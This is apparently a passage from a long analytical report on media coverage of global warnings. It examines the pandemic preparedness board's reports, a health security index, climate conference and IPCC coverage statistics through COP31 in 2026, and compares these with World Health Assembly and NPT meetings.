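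The report's seven demands were measurable, since each had a deadline, but governments and institutions could meet most of the tests attached to them by producing a document or appointing an official. Only one test named a sum of money, US$100 million a year, which is very little compared with a possible loss of US$3 trillion. Osterholm's complaint seems right on spending. Another test required the 2020 World Health Assembly to raise governments' contributions for preparedness, and that session lasted two days and met online.

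### Ten days of coverage

The first articles appeared on 17 September. KFF listed articles published by Reuters and Fast Company that day and by CNN and Devex, a news site for aid workers, the next day. Another KFF digest added the Guardian, Fortune, Vox, Insider and The Week. The Independent, CIDRAP and the broadcaster DW also reported the warning, DW in *World unprepared for pandemic, panel warns* (2019). Fortune's item, *Experts Warn We Aren't Prepared for a Global Health Crisis* (Mukherjee, 2019), ran in a newsletter.

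All of this came before the official launch in New York, which globalhealth.no's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics* dates to 22 September. The Board had timed publication for the opening of the UN General Assembly. Alex Ross, who ran its secretariat, said in *New report warns of the consequences of inaction on preparedness* (Ravelo, 2019) that he wanted to reach foreign and finance ministers as well as health ministers, who already understood the problem.

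Coverage lasted at least ten days. KFF's *Media Outlets Continue To Cover Inaugural Report From Global Preparedness Monitoring Board* lists two articles from 27 September, one by the American broadcaster VOA and one in a specialist publication on homeland security. Most of the other known articles date from 17 to 20 September, so coverage was probably heaviest for about four days and sparse afterward. The known articles are not a full count, and nobody seems to have measured what share of that week's news the coverage made up. The warning did reach non-specialists, including Facebook users in South Africa, who saw it through a Daily Mail story that the platform flagged as possibly false. Ancer's *Yes, WHO report warns global flu outbreak could circle world* checked the story for the fact-checking site Africa Check and found that the report was real.

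Journalists misreported the report's most widely repeated figure. In the report, 36 hours is how long a journey between any two places can take. The press release, which survives as National Academy of Medicine's *World at risk from deadly pandemics*, turned this into a disease "spreading around the world in less than 36 hours". The headline of New York Daily News' *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people* (2019) had all 80 million dying within 36 hours, and VOA's headline of 27 September had millions dying in that time. No known disease could do this. Several outlets also credited the warning to the WHO, including the Independent in Cockburn's *World facing 'acute risk of devastating disease pandemics'* (2019). This mistake probably helped draw attention to the warning, because readers had heard of the WHO.

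### A ranking five weeks later

On 24 October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. The index gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

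Unlike the Board's report, this second warning gave nearly every country its own score. It also ranked the countries, with the United States first. The Washington Post's story that day stressed that no country was fully prepared. The index was meant as an alarm, but four months later, on 26 February 2020, Donald Trump used it to reassure people. He held up a chart of the ranking at a White House news conference as evidence that the United States was the best prepared country in the world.

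The ranking proved a poor guide to how countries fared in the pandemic. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the United States as the developed country that the pandemic hit worst. The article reports on the PRIME Commission, a research project in 20 countries coordinated by the National University of Singapore and the Lancet. The commission named New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan among the countries that fared better. The index had badly underrated New Zealand, at 35th, but it had placed South Korea ninth and Finland tenth, so some of its high rankings held up.

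The commission says this happened because many countries relied on technical plans that left millions of people exposed. People in crowded flats could not isolate, and in Indonesia people without a national identity number could not get vaccinated. An index that gives points for laboratories and plans will mostly miss these problems, and it can't predict whether a president will use the laboratories. Death tolls are also a rough test of the index, because countries with older populations and better record-keeping will report more deaths.

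### Hindsight

The 2019 warnings looked prophetic once the pandemic had begun, and people cited them again. The science journalist Laurie Garrett had written about the Board's report in Foreign Policy on 20 September 2019, in a column titled *The World Knows an Apocalyptic Pandemic Is Coming*. Its subtitle, recorded in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Media/Policy Watch* (2019), was "But nobody is interested in doing anything about it." Garrett later put the column on her own website among her articles on COVID-19, at an address dated May 2020. She was complaining about inaction, in a widely read magazine, while many other outlets were covering the same report.

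In *Coronavirus Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, Osterholm (2020) quotes the end of an essay he published in 2005, where he asked what the verdict on the world's preparations would be. He now answers that it is damning. He compares one failure to hearing from meteorologists that a great hurricane will someday hit New Orleans and doing nothing about the levees, and a second to ignoring the storm once it is on the radar.

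The 2019 report dealt almost entirely with long-term preparation, and it was published only about three and a half months before the first reports from Wuhan. Even a government that accepted all of it immediately could not have trained nurses or built vaccine factories by January 2020. Such a government might have put some faster measures in place, such as appointing a coordinator, but these could not have prevented most of what followed.

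The Board also owes some of its reputation to timing. Osterholm gave much the same warning in 2005, 14 years before the virus emerged. Neither predicted a date, and if the virus had emerged in 2030, few people would now quote a report from 2019. But the Board does deserve credit for the detail of its warning. It expected a highly contagious and deadly respiratory disease to overwhelm most countries' health systems, and it worried that misinformation on social media was eroding trust in health workers.

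### From "A World in Disorder" to the Board's last year

The second report, "A World in Disorder", came out on 14 September 2020, the month the seven demands fell due. Medical Xpress' *World dangerously unprepared for next pandemic* (2020) reports the Board's conclusion that governments had made little progress. Reuters led on the "collective failure" of political leaders to heed warnings, and KFF Health News' *'We Are All Paying The Price'* (2020) took its headline from the report's line about insufficient spending. The KFF briefing also covered the WHO's announcement of a record 307,930 new cases in a day. Journalists were interested in the Board's verdict, but by then it was already clear to them that the world had been unprepared.

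In 2021 the Board backed a pandemic agreement, and As Sy complained that governments were negotiating "behind closed doors without those they will affect the most" (Devex, *High level body urges countries to forge a pandemic agreement*). GPMB's *A Fragile State of Preparedness* (2023) appeared during wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. At a press briefing before the launch, the Board's new co-chair, Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, said these wars were among the many reasons "to divide or distract countries" (Devex, *Mistrust curbs progress on pandemic preparedness, says monitoring body*). The Board published *The changing face of pandemic risk* in 2024. Its 2025 report, launched at the World Health Summit in Berlin, called for a system to track threats and vulnerabilities in real time (CIDRAP, *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*).

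The Board published its latest full report on 18 May 2026, the opening day of the World Health Assembly and the day after Tedros declared the Ebola emergency. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Board concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. Its most striking evidence concerns mpox vaccines, which took 24 to 27 months to reach poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*. Scientists had to invent the COVID-19 vaccines during that time, whereas a usable mpox vaccine already existed.

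The Board also notes in the report that the WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergency events in 2024 as in 2015, and takes this as a sign of growing risk. Some of the increase may come from better detection, which the Board had listed as an area of progress in 2019.

Newspapers in several countries covered the report straight away. Hindustan Times' *Frequent infectious disease outbreaks becoming more damaging* follows the Board's press release almost word for word. The Brussels Times' *World still remains ill-prepared for pandemic, experts warn* refers to governments ratifying the pandemic agreement "by 2025", although that year had already ended. News.at's *Experten warnen* included the passages on lost trust for Austrian readers. Business Standard, like the Independent in 2019, credited the warning to the WHO. News about Ebola did not entirely displace coverage of the report, but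 these articles suggest that reporters spent little time on the report.

The Board, whose mandate ends in 2026, asked governments to set up a permanent, independent monitor to replace it. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report* announced that a closing report on eight years of monitoring would be launched on 12 October.

Other monitors are closing too. The Independent Panel's *The current state of Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response monitoring* (2026) describes a survey of specialists that the Board and three other organisations ran because "key monitoring bodies are scheduled to sunset". The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) reports the results. The specialists described existing monitoring as fragmented, underfunded, and largely voluntary or based on countries' self-reports.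 The organisers had an obvious interest in the answer, but the Board had made the same complaint about self-reporting in 2019, when its future was not in question.

Governments had a chance to respond at a UN meeting on pandemics on 25 September 2026. Four days earlier, Cullinan had called the draft declaration "thin on practical implementation plans". The General Assembly adopted it on 13 October, according to WAM's *WHO welcomes adoption of UN political declaration on pandemic prevention* (2026). The vote was 153 to 3, with two abstentions. In *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, the campaign coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR welcomed the declaration but said it contained few measurable or time-bound commitments. The coalition was pleased that governments would review progress in about two years, but did not mention a permanent monitor.

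### Panic and neglect

The Board's best-known phrase, "cycle of panic and neglect", comes from the co-chairs' foreword to "A World at Risk". They used it to describe a habit of ramping up efforts during a serious threat and then forgetting about them. The idea resembles the issue-attention cycle, but it concerns what governments do and spend, so the amount of news coverage cannot confirm or refute it.

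The evidence from 2019 supports the neglect half of the claim fairly well. The Board had reviewed the recommendations that expert panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found many of them "poorly implemented, or not implemented at all". Only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build those capacities, but its members had not monitored whether they kept that promise. None of the 59 countries with national plans had fully financed them. Ross told Ravelo that a lot of money had gone into the response to each outbreak since SARS, but that it "simply disappears right afterwards".

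Showing a cycle would require yearly figures for preparedness spending that rise and fall with several outbreaks, and these are hard to find. The Board reports that development aid for health rose during the COVID-19 pandemic and has since fallen back to its 2009 level. But this aid also pays for malaria nets and maternity wards, and rich countries have been cutting foreign aid in general, so the fall doesn't show that they forgot about pandemics in particular. National budgets would be better evidence, but a pandemic financing panel reconvened by the G20 found that countries do not track this spending sufficiently, according to allAfrica's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action From G20*.

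The people who describe the cycle are also a small group. Victor Dzau, who co-chaired the G20 panel and said the world had "become distracted", was a member of the Board in 2019, and the American academy he led helped to run the survey on monitoring. They may well be right, but their reports are less independent of one another than the number of panels suggests.

Some efforts have also lasted after attention faded. After the West African epidemic, the WHO gained a standing emergencies programme, which the Board said had significantly improved outbreak response. In 2017, several governments and foundations created a coalition to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. COVID-19 led to the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, amended health regulations and the pandemic agreement, which is still unfinished. South Korea suffered a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015 and contained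 a possible second one in 2018. Preparedness has lost some ground between crises without falling all the way back to where it started. Institutions tend to last, though their funding is much less reliable.

No health subject has had more attention than COVID-19, yet the pandemic led to new institutions without lasting finance, which suggests that lack of news coverage was not the main obstacle. In the UN declaration of October 2026, governments that had all lived through the pandemic acknowledged a funding gap of about US$15 billion a year. Cullinan blames other global crises for making leaders less willing to act, which means they knew about the problem but gave it lower priority.

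Coverage may still matter. Four days of headlines in September 2019 put no politician's job at risk, but nobody knows what several years of steady reporting on unfinanced national plans would have done. Ross's own explanation was that a country has little incentive to volunteer for another assessment if the first was painful, produced a bad result and brought no money to fix it.

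## The UN climate conferences and climate science reports

Coverage of climate change is much better documented than coverage of nuclear or pandemic warnings. Researchers have counted newspaper articles on climate change for decades, and some have estimated how many result from the yearly UN conference. Their figures can be used to test the second part of the claim of neglect, that the conference reliably raises coverage even without a disaster.

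The conference, or COP, lasts about two weeks and usually takes place in November. Officials negotiate on emissions, money and the rules of the Paris Agreement. National leaders often speak near the start, and ministers try to settle the remaining disputes at the end. A separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988, reports on the science. Hundreds of scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and governments approve the summaries line by line. A full assessment comes out in several volumes every six or seven years, with shorter reports on single subjects in between.

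### Nine million articles from Germany

A 2024 study of nine German newspapers gives the most detailed estimate of how much these events add to news coverage. *Protests spark media attention about climate change*, by the study's lead author, explains the work for general readers. The lead author and two colleagues collected what the papers published in print and online between 1990 and 2021. The papers included the left-wing daily *taz*, the business daily *Handelsblatt* and the weekly *Der Spiegel*.

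Of nearly 8.7 million articles, 90,515 contained at least one term from a list of climate words, or about 1 per cent. The researchers also calculated the share of such articles for each newspaper in each week, and these shares averaged 1.56 per cent. This average is higher because it counts each newspaper's week equally, and the weeks with the most articles had lower climate shares.

The regression controls for the year, a smooth long-term trend and each newspaper's usual level of climate coverage. The usual level matters because *Die Zeit* mentioned climate change in 2.8 per cent of its articles and the *Hamburger Abendblatt* in only 0.7 per cent. The regression estimates the effect of a conference in its opening week, the three weeks before and the five weeks after.

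The model has separate terms for other events, including elections, Nobel Prizes, and extreme weather in Germany and abroad. Without those terms, the estimated effect of the conference could include the effect of a flood in the same week.

| Event | Effect in the week of the event (percentage points) | Total effect (percentage points) | Weeks in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 0.80 | 2.6 | 5 |
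| IPCC publication | 0.61 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Extreme rainfall in Germany | – | 0.88 | 2 |
| New German climate law | 0.14 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Climate protest | 0.17 | 0.49 | 4 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |

The conference drew much more coverage than the science reports. Coverage began to rise the week before the conference opened, peaked during the two weeks of negotiations and stayed high for about two weeks afterwards. The estimate for the opening week has a margin of error of 0.13 points either way, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

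An IPCC report had the next largest effect on coverage, but a shorter one. Coverage rose in the week before publication and the week of publication, with no clearly detectable increase after that. Governments usually hold their approval session in the days before a report comes out, which may explain why the rise began early.

Heat waves kill more people in Germany than any other extreme weather, yet they added only about a quarter as much climate coverage as extreme rainfall did. Rainfall had its strongest effect on coverage a week later, probably because the full damage took that long to become clear.

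The results held up when the researchers left out single events one at a time, changed the keywords, removed duplicate articles and controlled for the season. The seasonal control is important for the COP, which nearly always meets late in the year. The researchers acknowledge that a keyword search counts an article that mentions climate change only in its last sentence the same as one entirely about it. They also did not measure tone, so some of the extra articles may have been hostile to climate policy or sceptical about the science.

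### A newspaper with 1,000 articles a week

A hypothetical newspaper that publishes 1,000 articles a week and matches the German averages would mention climate change in about 16 of them in a typical week. In the week a COP opens, the conference would add 8 more, an increase of 51 per cent, for a total of about 24.

The five-week figure of 2.6 points is the sum of the weekly effects; on average, the climate share was about half a point higher over those weeks. The newspaper publishes 5,000 articles in that time, of which about 78 would normally mention climate change. The conference adds 26, for a total of 104. An IPCC report adds 11 articles over two weeks, on top of the usual 31, and a heat wave adds about 2.

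Over a whole year, the same newspaper would publish about 810 articles that mention climate change, or about two a day. The COP adds 26 of these, roughly 3 per cent. It has the largest effect of any event in the study, but the great majority of climate coverage would probably appear without it.

### The climate attention ratio

An event can raise newspapers' climate coverage through reports on the event that mention climate change, or through other climate articles that do not mention the event. To distinguish the two, the researchers devised the climate attention ratio, which divides an event's effect on climate coverage by its effect on coverage of the event itself, both measured in the week of the event. A ratio above 1 means that climate coverage grew by more than coverage of the event, while a ratio below 1 means that many articles on the event did not mention climate change.

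The table below applies the ratios to the invented newspaper. The number of extra articles about each event is the effect on climate coverage divided by the ratio.

| Event | Extra climate articles | Extra articles about the event | Climate attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate protest | 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.34 |
| New German climate law | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.73 |
| IPCC publication | 6.1 | 4.7 | 1.31 |
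| COP | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.03 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 2.3 | 13 | 0.18 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 2.7 | 16 | 0.17 |

The COP's ratio is close to 1 because articles about a climate conference almost always mention the climate, and newspapers published almost no other extra climate articles. Reporters covered the negotiations, and the effect faded soon after the talks ended. Heat waves produced many articles about the heat, but most did not mention climate change. Leaders at G7 summits discuss many subjects, so a low ratio is unsurprising for those meetings.

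Protests have by far the highest ratio, but 3.34 is a large multiple of a very small number. In the invented newspaper, a protest adds about one climate article that does not mention the protest, and an IPCC report adds slightly more than one. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that both prompt journalists to write about climate change more generally.

The method may also overstate the effect of protests. An article counted as protest coverage only if it named the group behind the protest and contained both a protest word and a climate word. An article about students marching for the climate that named no group would have counted as climate coverage but not as protest coverage, which raises the ratio. The ratio stayed similar when the researchers tried other keywords. Protesters may also choose to protest in weeks when climate policy is already in the news. The study controls for several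 such occasions but probably not all of them.

### How the effect grew

The researchers also ran the model separately for each decade. A COP added 0.56 points in its opening week between 1992 and 2001, 0.51 points between 2002 and 2011, and 1.4 points between 2012 and 2021. IPCC publications had no detectable effect in the first decade on climate coverage, or even on coverage of the reports themselves. They added 0.80 points in the second decade and 1.14 in the third.

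Nearly every kind of event followed this pattern. G7 and G8 summits reduced climate coverage in the 1990s, presumably because other subjects on the leaders' agenda took up the space, but added 0.79 points in the latest decade. Heat waves had no detectable effect before 2012. The researchers offer three explanations but do not test them against each other: journalists became more aware of climate change, the weather and the protests became more severe, and people came to link each event more closely to the climate.

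Ordinary climate coverage also grew over the three decades, which complicates the comparison. If the share of a newspaper's coverage normally given to climate doubles, a conference that always raises that share by half will add twice as many percentage points. The COP's effect in percentage points nearly tripled from the middle decade to the latest, but its effect relative to ordinary coverage may have grown much less.

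The COP was the only event that clearly raised climate coverage in the 1990s, when climate change was a much smaller subject. This is the most interesting result for other scheduled events because it suggests that a conference can attract coverage before its issue is prominent. However, German newspapers had a particular reason to pay attention, since three of the eight sessions between 1995 and 2001 took place in Germany, one in Berlin and two in Bonn, and several of the nine newspapers are based in Berlin. A study of French or Canadian newspapers might have found a smaller effect in those years.

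The IPCC result is weaker evidence because the panel published few reports in the 1990s, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

### Other countries

Studies of other countries are less detailed but point the same way. In a 2013 study, Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer measured the share of newspaper articles about climate change in 27 countries from 1996 to 2010 and compared it with each country's emissions, climate policies and exposure to damage. Coverage grew in every country, though from very different levels. It was especially high in countries that depended heavily on fossil fuels and had promised to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Newspapers thus seem to have given the subject more space in countries with more at stake in the negotiations, although the comparison cannot show what the conferences themselves contributed.

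The same three researchers tested that more directly in a 2014 study of newspapers in Australia, Germany and India over the same fifteen years. They used regressions to see whether coverage followed the weather, political and scientific events, or the work of campaign groups. The UN conferences raised coverage in all three countries, while extreme weather did so only in Germany. The COP effect therefore extends beyond Germany, but the nine-newspaper study's findings on floods may apply only there.

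There is less evidence about coverage of IPCC reports outside Germany. The climate researcher Mike Hulme counted 55 articles in British newspapers on the IPCC's 2007 reports, so the reports did make the news. But the count doesn't show whether they increased climate coverage, because it includes neither the total number of articles published nor an ordinary period for comparison.

### The fall since 2021

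The German data end in 2021, the peak year for climate coverage worldwide. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries and counts items that contain "climate change" or "global warming", or the equivalent in 13 other languages. According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), coverage fell 14 per cent in 2025 and was 38 per cent below its 2021 level. The year ranked tenth of the 22 on record, behind 2007.

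Worldwide newspaper coverage of climate change was lower in late 2025 than a year earlier, even in the month of the UN conference. In October, it was 23 per cent lower than in October 2024 (MeCCO, *A crucial turning point*, 2025). In November, when COP30 met in Belém, Brazil, coverage rose 23 per cent from October but was still 24 per cent lower than in November 2024 (MeCCO, *Moral failure and deadly negligence*, 2025). In December, it fell 40 per cent from November and was 27 per cent lower than a year before (MeCCO, *The climate crisis intensifies*, 2025).

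These percentages let readers compare COP30 with the previous conference, which met in Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024. In the table, October 2025 equals 100.

| | October | November (COP) | December | Rise from October to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 162 | 101 | 25% |
| 2025 | 100 | 123 | 74 | 23% |

Coverage was about a quarter lower in 2025, but it rose by almost the same proportion in the month of the conference. This suggests that the COP still brings a burst of coverage, but from a lower base. The American presidential election, also in November 2024, may have contributed to that year's rise, in which case the Baku conference raised coverage by less than 25 per cent.

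These simple monthly comparisons have none of the German study's controls and can be badly misleading. In November 2021, the month of the Glasgow conference, coverage was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier but no higher than in October, according to MeCCO's *The real mask-to-mask climate negotiations* (2021). October was not an ordinary month, because the conference opened on the 31st after weeks of previews. Comparing only October and November would therefore make it look as if one of the best-known COPs had no effect on coverage.

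Coverage rose worldwide in November 2025, but the change varied widely by region. It increased by 48 per cent in Latin America, where the conference took place, by 43 per cent in Oceania, by 25 per cent in the European Union and by 18 per cent in Asia. It fell by 9 per cent in Africa and by 42 per cent in the Middle East. In December, coverage in Latin America fell by 61 per cent, the steepest drop of any region.

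### A conference without a spike

The clearest exception was the United States. MeCCO's annual review quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who noted that the five leading American newspapers it tracks published 362 articles on climate change in November 2025, fewer than in any other month of that year except May. The late-year conferences usually produce a peak in these figures, he wrote, but this time there was "no resulting spike in U.S. coverage". MeCCO's North American total still rose by 9 per cent, presumably because of increased coverage in the three Canadian newspapers that it also includes.

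American television gave COP30 even less attention. In *Corporate broadcast news covered this year's COP30 global climate summit*, Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, counted two minutes of coverage on the corporate broadcast networks and just over three hours on the main cable channels. Its *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025* reports that ABC, CBS and NBC aired 8 hours and 25 minutes of climate coverage in all of 2025, down from 23 hours in 2022.

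One explanation Mooney mentions is that the Trump administration sent no delegation to Belém. With no American negotiators to follow, reporters lost some obvious stories and perhaps some of their sense of urgency. He thinks a broader shift away from seeing climate change as urgent mattered more. Both could be true, but the administration's absence better explains the missing spike. A general decline would make coverage lower than in the previous November, but would not by itself stop it from rising between October and November, as it still did in Europe and Asia.

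Unscheduled events did move American coverage that year. In January 2025, wildfires destroyed parts of Los Angeles and Donald Trump returned to office. Climate coverage rose 60 per cent from December in American newspapers and 168 per cent on American television. Worldwide coverage rose 27 per cent, to about 128 on the scale used above. That was slightly higher than in the month of COP30, so the conference was not the year's high point for climate coverage. Part of the rise was a return to normal, because December is usually a quiet month for climate news. The German researchers found that COPs drew more attention than any other event on average over three decades, but a single disaster or election can draw more.

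### Why coverage fell

MeCCO counts articles and broadcasts, so its totals would also fall if news organisations published less. But the share of American online articles that mention climate change has fallen too, which suggests that lower output is not the whole explanation and that outlets have turned to other subjects. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) republishes the press watchdog FAIR's analysis of 248 American online news outlets. The phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4 per cent of their articles in 2021 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, the figure was 1.1 per cent, down from 1.9 per cent in the same months of 2021. Some writers may have switched to other terms, such as "extreme weather", but that is unlikely to account for a drop of nearly half.

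Experts are not sure why coverage fell, according to the environmental news site Grist, which suggests that the climate law the United States passed in 2022 may have made the subject seem less urgent. Newsrooms have also lost specialists. A white paper from Covering Climate Now, a group that helps journalists report on climate, describes deep cuts to the climate teams at the *Washington Post* and CBS (The Nation (2026)). These cuts can explain a drop at particular organisations, but they are a less convincing explanation for a worldwide decline that began in 2022. Editors may also have cut the teams because they thought interest had already faded.

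Mooney blames fatigue, partly due to governments' failure to make much progress. Anthony Downs expected similar discouragement after a burst of alarm, although climate change has been through several such bursts, with peaks in 2007, 2009 and 2021. A yearly conference does not seem to prevent attention from declining between them.

The decline continued into 2026 but slowed. Coverage in the first five months was 35 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025 (MeCCO, *We live in troubled times*, 2026). The year-on-year gap for individual months narrowed from 28 per cent in May to 9 per cent in July (MeCCO, *Uncharted territory*, 2026) and 2 per cent in August (MeCCO, *Windfall war profits*, 2026). Over the first eight months, coverage was 25 per cent lower than a year earlier.

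No climate conference took place in those summer months. Europe had record heat, wildfires and a severe drought, and at the end of August a glacier collapse caused a flood on the border between Nepal and Tibet that killed hundreds of people. August climate coverage was 33 per cent higher than a year earlier in the European Union, but lower in North America, Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania. The heat, fires and drought seem to have revived coverage in Europe. The flood did not lift Asia's total for August, but much of the reporting on it may have fallen in September.

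### Antalya, November 2026

COP31 opened in Antalya, Türkiye, with the usual signs of interest. Nearly 4,000 journalists from more than 190 countries were accredited, according to a Turkish government count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 draws nearly 4,000 journalists to Antalya* (2026). The conference had more registered participants than any of the previous thirty, though Bianet's *Unanswered questions at COP31* notes that the government had issued nearly 14,000 guest passes.

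Accreditation is a poor guide to coverage, as the stringers of Geneva showed in 1968, and it did not guarantee access at COP31 in Antalya. Tosun (2026) reports in *COP31'de liderler zirvesini Türkiye'den gazeteciler takip edemiyor* that many journalists from Türkiye could not follow the leaders' meeting on 11 November. Access became easier once the leaders had left, but Bianet describes reporters who still struggled to get answers. At one press conference, the head of the International Energy Agency praised the high turnout. When a reporter asked him afterwards whether electrification alone would be enough without a faster end to coal, he replied briefly and walked away.

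No count of the coverage seems to be available yet. A rise of about a quarter from October to November would match the last two conferences. Coverage in the American newspapers did not spike in 2025, so their figures will be worth checking separately to see whether that was a one-off.

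## What separates the climate calendar from the nuclear and pandemic ones

Failure to reach agreement does not explain why the nuclear and pandemic meetings drew less coverage than the climate ones, because climate conferences can also end without agreement. COP31 in Antalya was due to finish on Friday 20 November, but disputes over fossil fuels and finance extended it to Sunday afternoon, making it the longest climate conference ever, according to allAfrica. It still ended without the overall agreement its presidency had wanted, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had also ended without a text. The parties at Copenhagen in 2009 never formally adopted their accord, yet that was one of the peak years for climate coverage.

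| Feature | UN climate conference | World Health Assembly | NPT review conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Yearly | Yearly | Every five years, with preparatory meetings in three of the years between |
| Length | About two weeks | Six days in 2026 | Four weeks |
| Press access | Video feeds from plenaries and negotiation rooms; much private bargaining | Live public video; some private drafting groups | Plenaries and main committees normally open; the rest private |
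| Heads of state or government | 72 expected in 2026 | At least two in person in 2026 | Usually ministers; Iran's president came in 2010 |
| Crowd | 42,618 in 2025, including staff | More than 4,000 before COVID-19 | Unknown |
| Media representatives | 2,452 in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number or deadline | The 1.5°C limit, national targets, sums of money | Nearly 70 agenda items, some with deadlines | A text or no text on the last day |
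| Organised protest | Yes, with rival gatherings | Unknown | Campaigners attend; protests unknown |
| Stakes in home politics | High in many countries | High in a few disputes | High in a few countries |
| Specialist reporters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis under way | Coverage rises without one | Ebola and hantavirus in 2026 | War over Iran in 2026 |
| Evidence on coverage | Counts in several countries | Complaints | Complaints, and an American news index for 2010 |

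The entries on domestic politics are judgements, and "unknown" does not mean "none". Three meetings are too few to calculate how much each feature contributes to public attention. The comparison can only show that a feature is not enough on its own to draw attention, when a quiet meeting also has it. Even that assumes that the Assembly and the treaty conference are quiet, and the evidence for this is mostly complaints.

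### Attendance

UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) gives the final figures for COP30 in Belém. Of the 42,618 people on site, 16,506 came on national badges, 9,433 came from 1,932 non-governmental organisations, and 2,452 came from 930 media outlets. Another 10,786 were technicians, guards, volunteers and other staff.

The figures for Antalya are larger but less reliable. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) found 92,934 people registered to attend in person, including 3,645 from the media. More than 14,000 were guests of the host country, compared with about 1,000 for Belém. Many people who register never arrive. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* gave a provisional total of 56,118 for Belém, and the final total was about a quarter lower. A similar drop would leave Antalya with about 71,000, fewer than the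 80,000 or more who attended COP28 in Dubai. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* gives 124,611 registered participants. Its media figure is also 3,645, so it too probably counts registrations.

Daily entries make a fairer comparison, although each host counted its own. About 45,000 people entered the official zone in Antalya on its busiest day, according to Mynet's *COP31, en fazla ziyaretçi alan iklim konferansı oldu*. The peak in Belém was 23,006, according to COP30's *The Amazon takes center stage in the global climate agenda*.

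The World Health Assembly is much smaller than the climate conference. Irwin (2020), in *Reforming the World Health Assembly*, asked whether more than 4,000 people needed to attend. *Does global health governance walk the talk?* covers 10,944 delegations to the Assembly between 1948 and 2021, with a total of 75,815 members, or about seven each. At Belém the average party had about 40 official delegates, or 87 including "overflow" badges. Recent Assembly delegations may be larger than the long-run average, but they would have to be several times larger to match those at Belém.

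### Rhythm, length and open doors

The World Health Assembly has met regularly since 1948 without acquiring the climate conference's reputation, so a yearly schedule probably doesn't explain that conference's coverage by itself. Nuclear meetings are also frequent. The review conference is held every five years, but Parsa (2025) explains in *The 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* that each cycle also has three preparatory meetings, so the parties normally meet in four years out of five. News editors therefore have an occasion for a nuclear story in most years.

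Nobody has measured how the Assembly affects coverage, so the meeting may get more attention than people think. If so, the claim of neglect would be wrong about the pandemic calendar, and there would be less of a gap to explain.

The length of an event does not explain its coverage either. The six-day Assembly seems to attract less coverage than the two-week climate conference, but the Nuclear Security Summits, which took about two days, and the Doomsday Clock, which takes one news conference, both made news.

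Limited press access may reduce coverage of the treaty conference. Parsa attended the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference. Transparency was the meeting's main topic, but the final session, which discussed it at length, was closed. Limited access can't explain the Assembly's obscurity, though, because WHO streams the sessions live and keeps recordings. The climate conference does more to help reporters on site. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the media centre in Antalya had room for 5,000 journalists, and a control room handled video and audio from plenaries and negotiation rooms. Such facilities are probably more a result of press interest than a cause of it, since no host would build a centre that size for a small press corps.

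### Leaders

Before the Antalya conference, the Turkish environment ministry announced that 102 leaders from 95 countries and seven international organisations would attend. The breakdown in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye to host COP31 with 102 leaders from 95 countries* lists 72 heads of state or government, along with vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and three princes. TRT Haber's *COP31'de iklim değişikliğiyle mücadelede 46 kararda uzlaşı*, published after the conference by the Turkish state broadcaster, also reports that 102 leaders attended, so it may be repeating the ministry's list.

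Most of the biggest powers did not send their leaders. Exame's *COP31 caminha para ser a maior da história* (2026) cites a provisional UN list on which 77 countries had a head of state or government as their speaker. Only five of them were in the G20 group of large economies: Türkiye, Australia, Britain, Brazil and China. About a third of the leaders were African, and a quarter came from small island states.

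Far fewer leaders went to the 2026 World Health Assembly. Ghana's president, John Mahama, spoke there as guest of honour, while the president of Syria and the prime minister of Barbados sent video messages, according to WHO. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Tedros* that Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, also attended.

The other cases give some support to the idea that leaders' attendance draws coverage. The first Nuclear Security Summit, which heads of government attended, received far more American coverage than the treaty conference three weeks later. In the study of nine German newspapers, a G7 or G8 summit added about twice as many articles about itself in its opening week as a COP did. Leaders clearly can bring coverage, but the Doomsday Clock gets coverage without them. German coverage of the COP also stayed high for weeks, whereas the leaders' summit in Antalya lasted two days.

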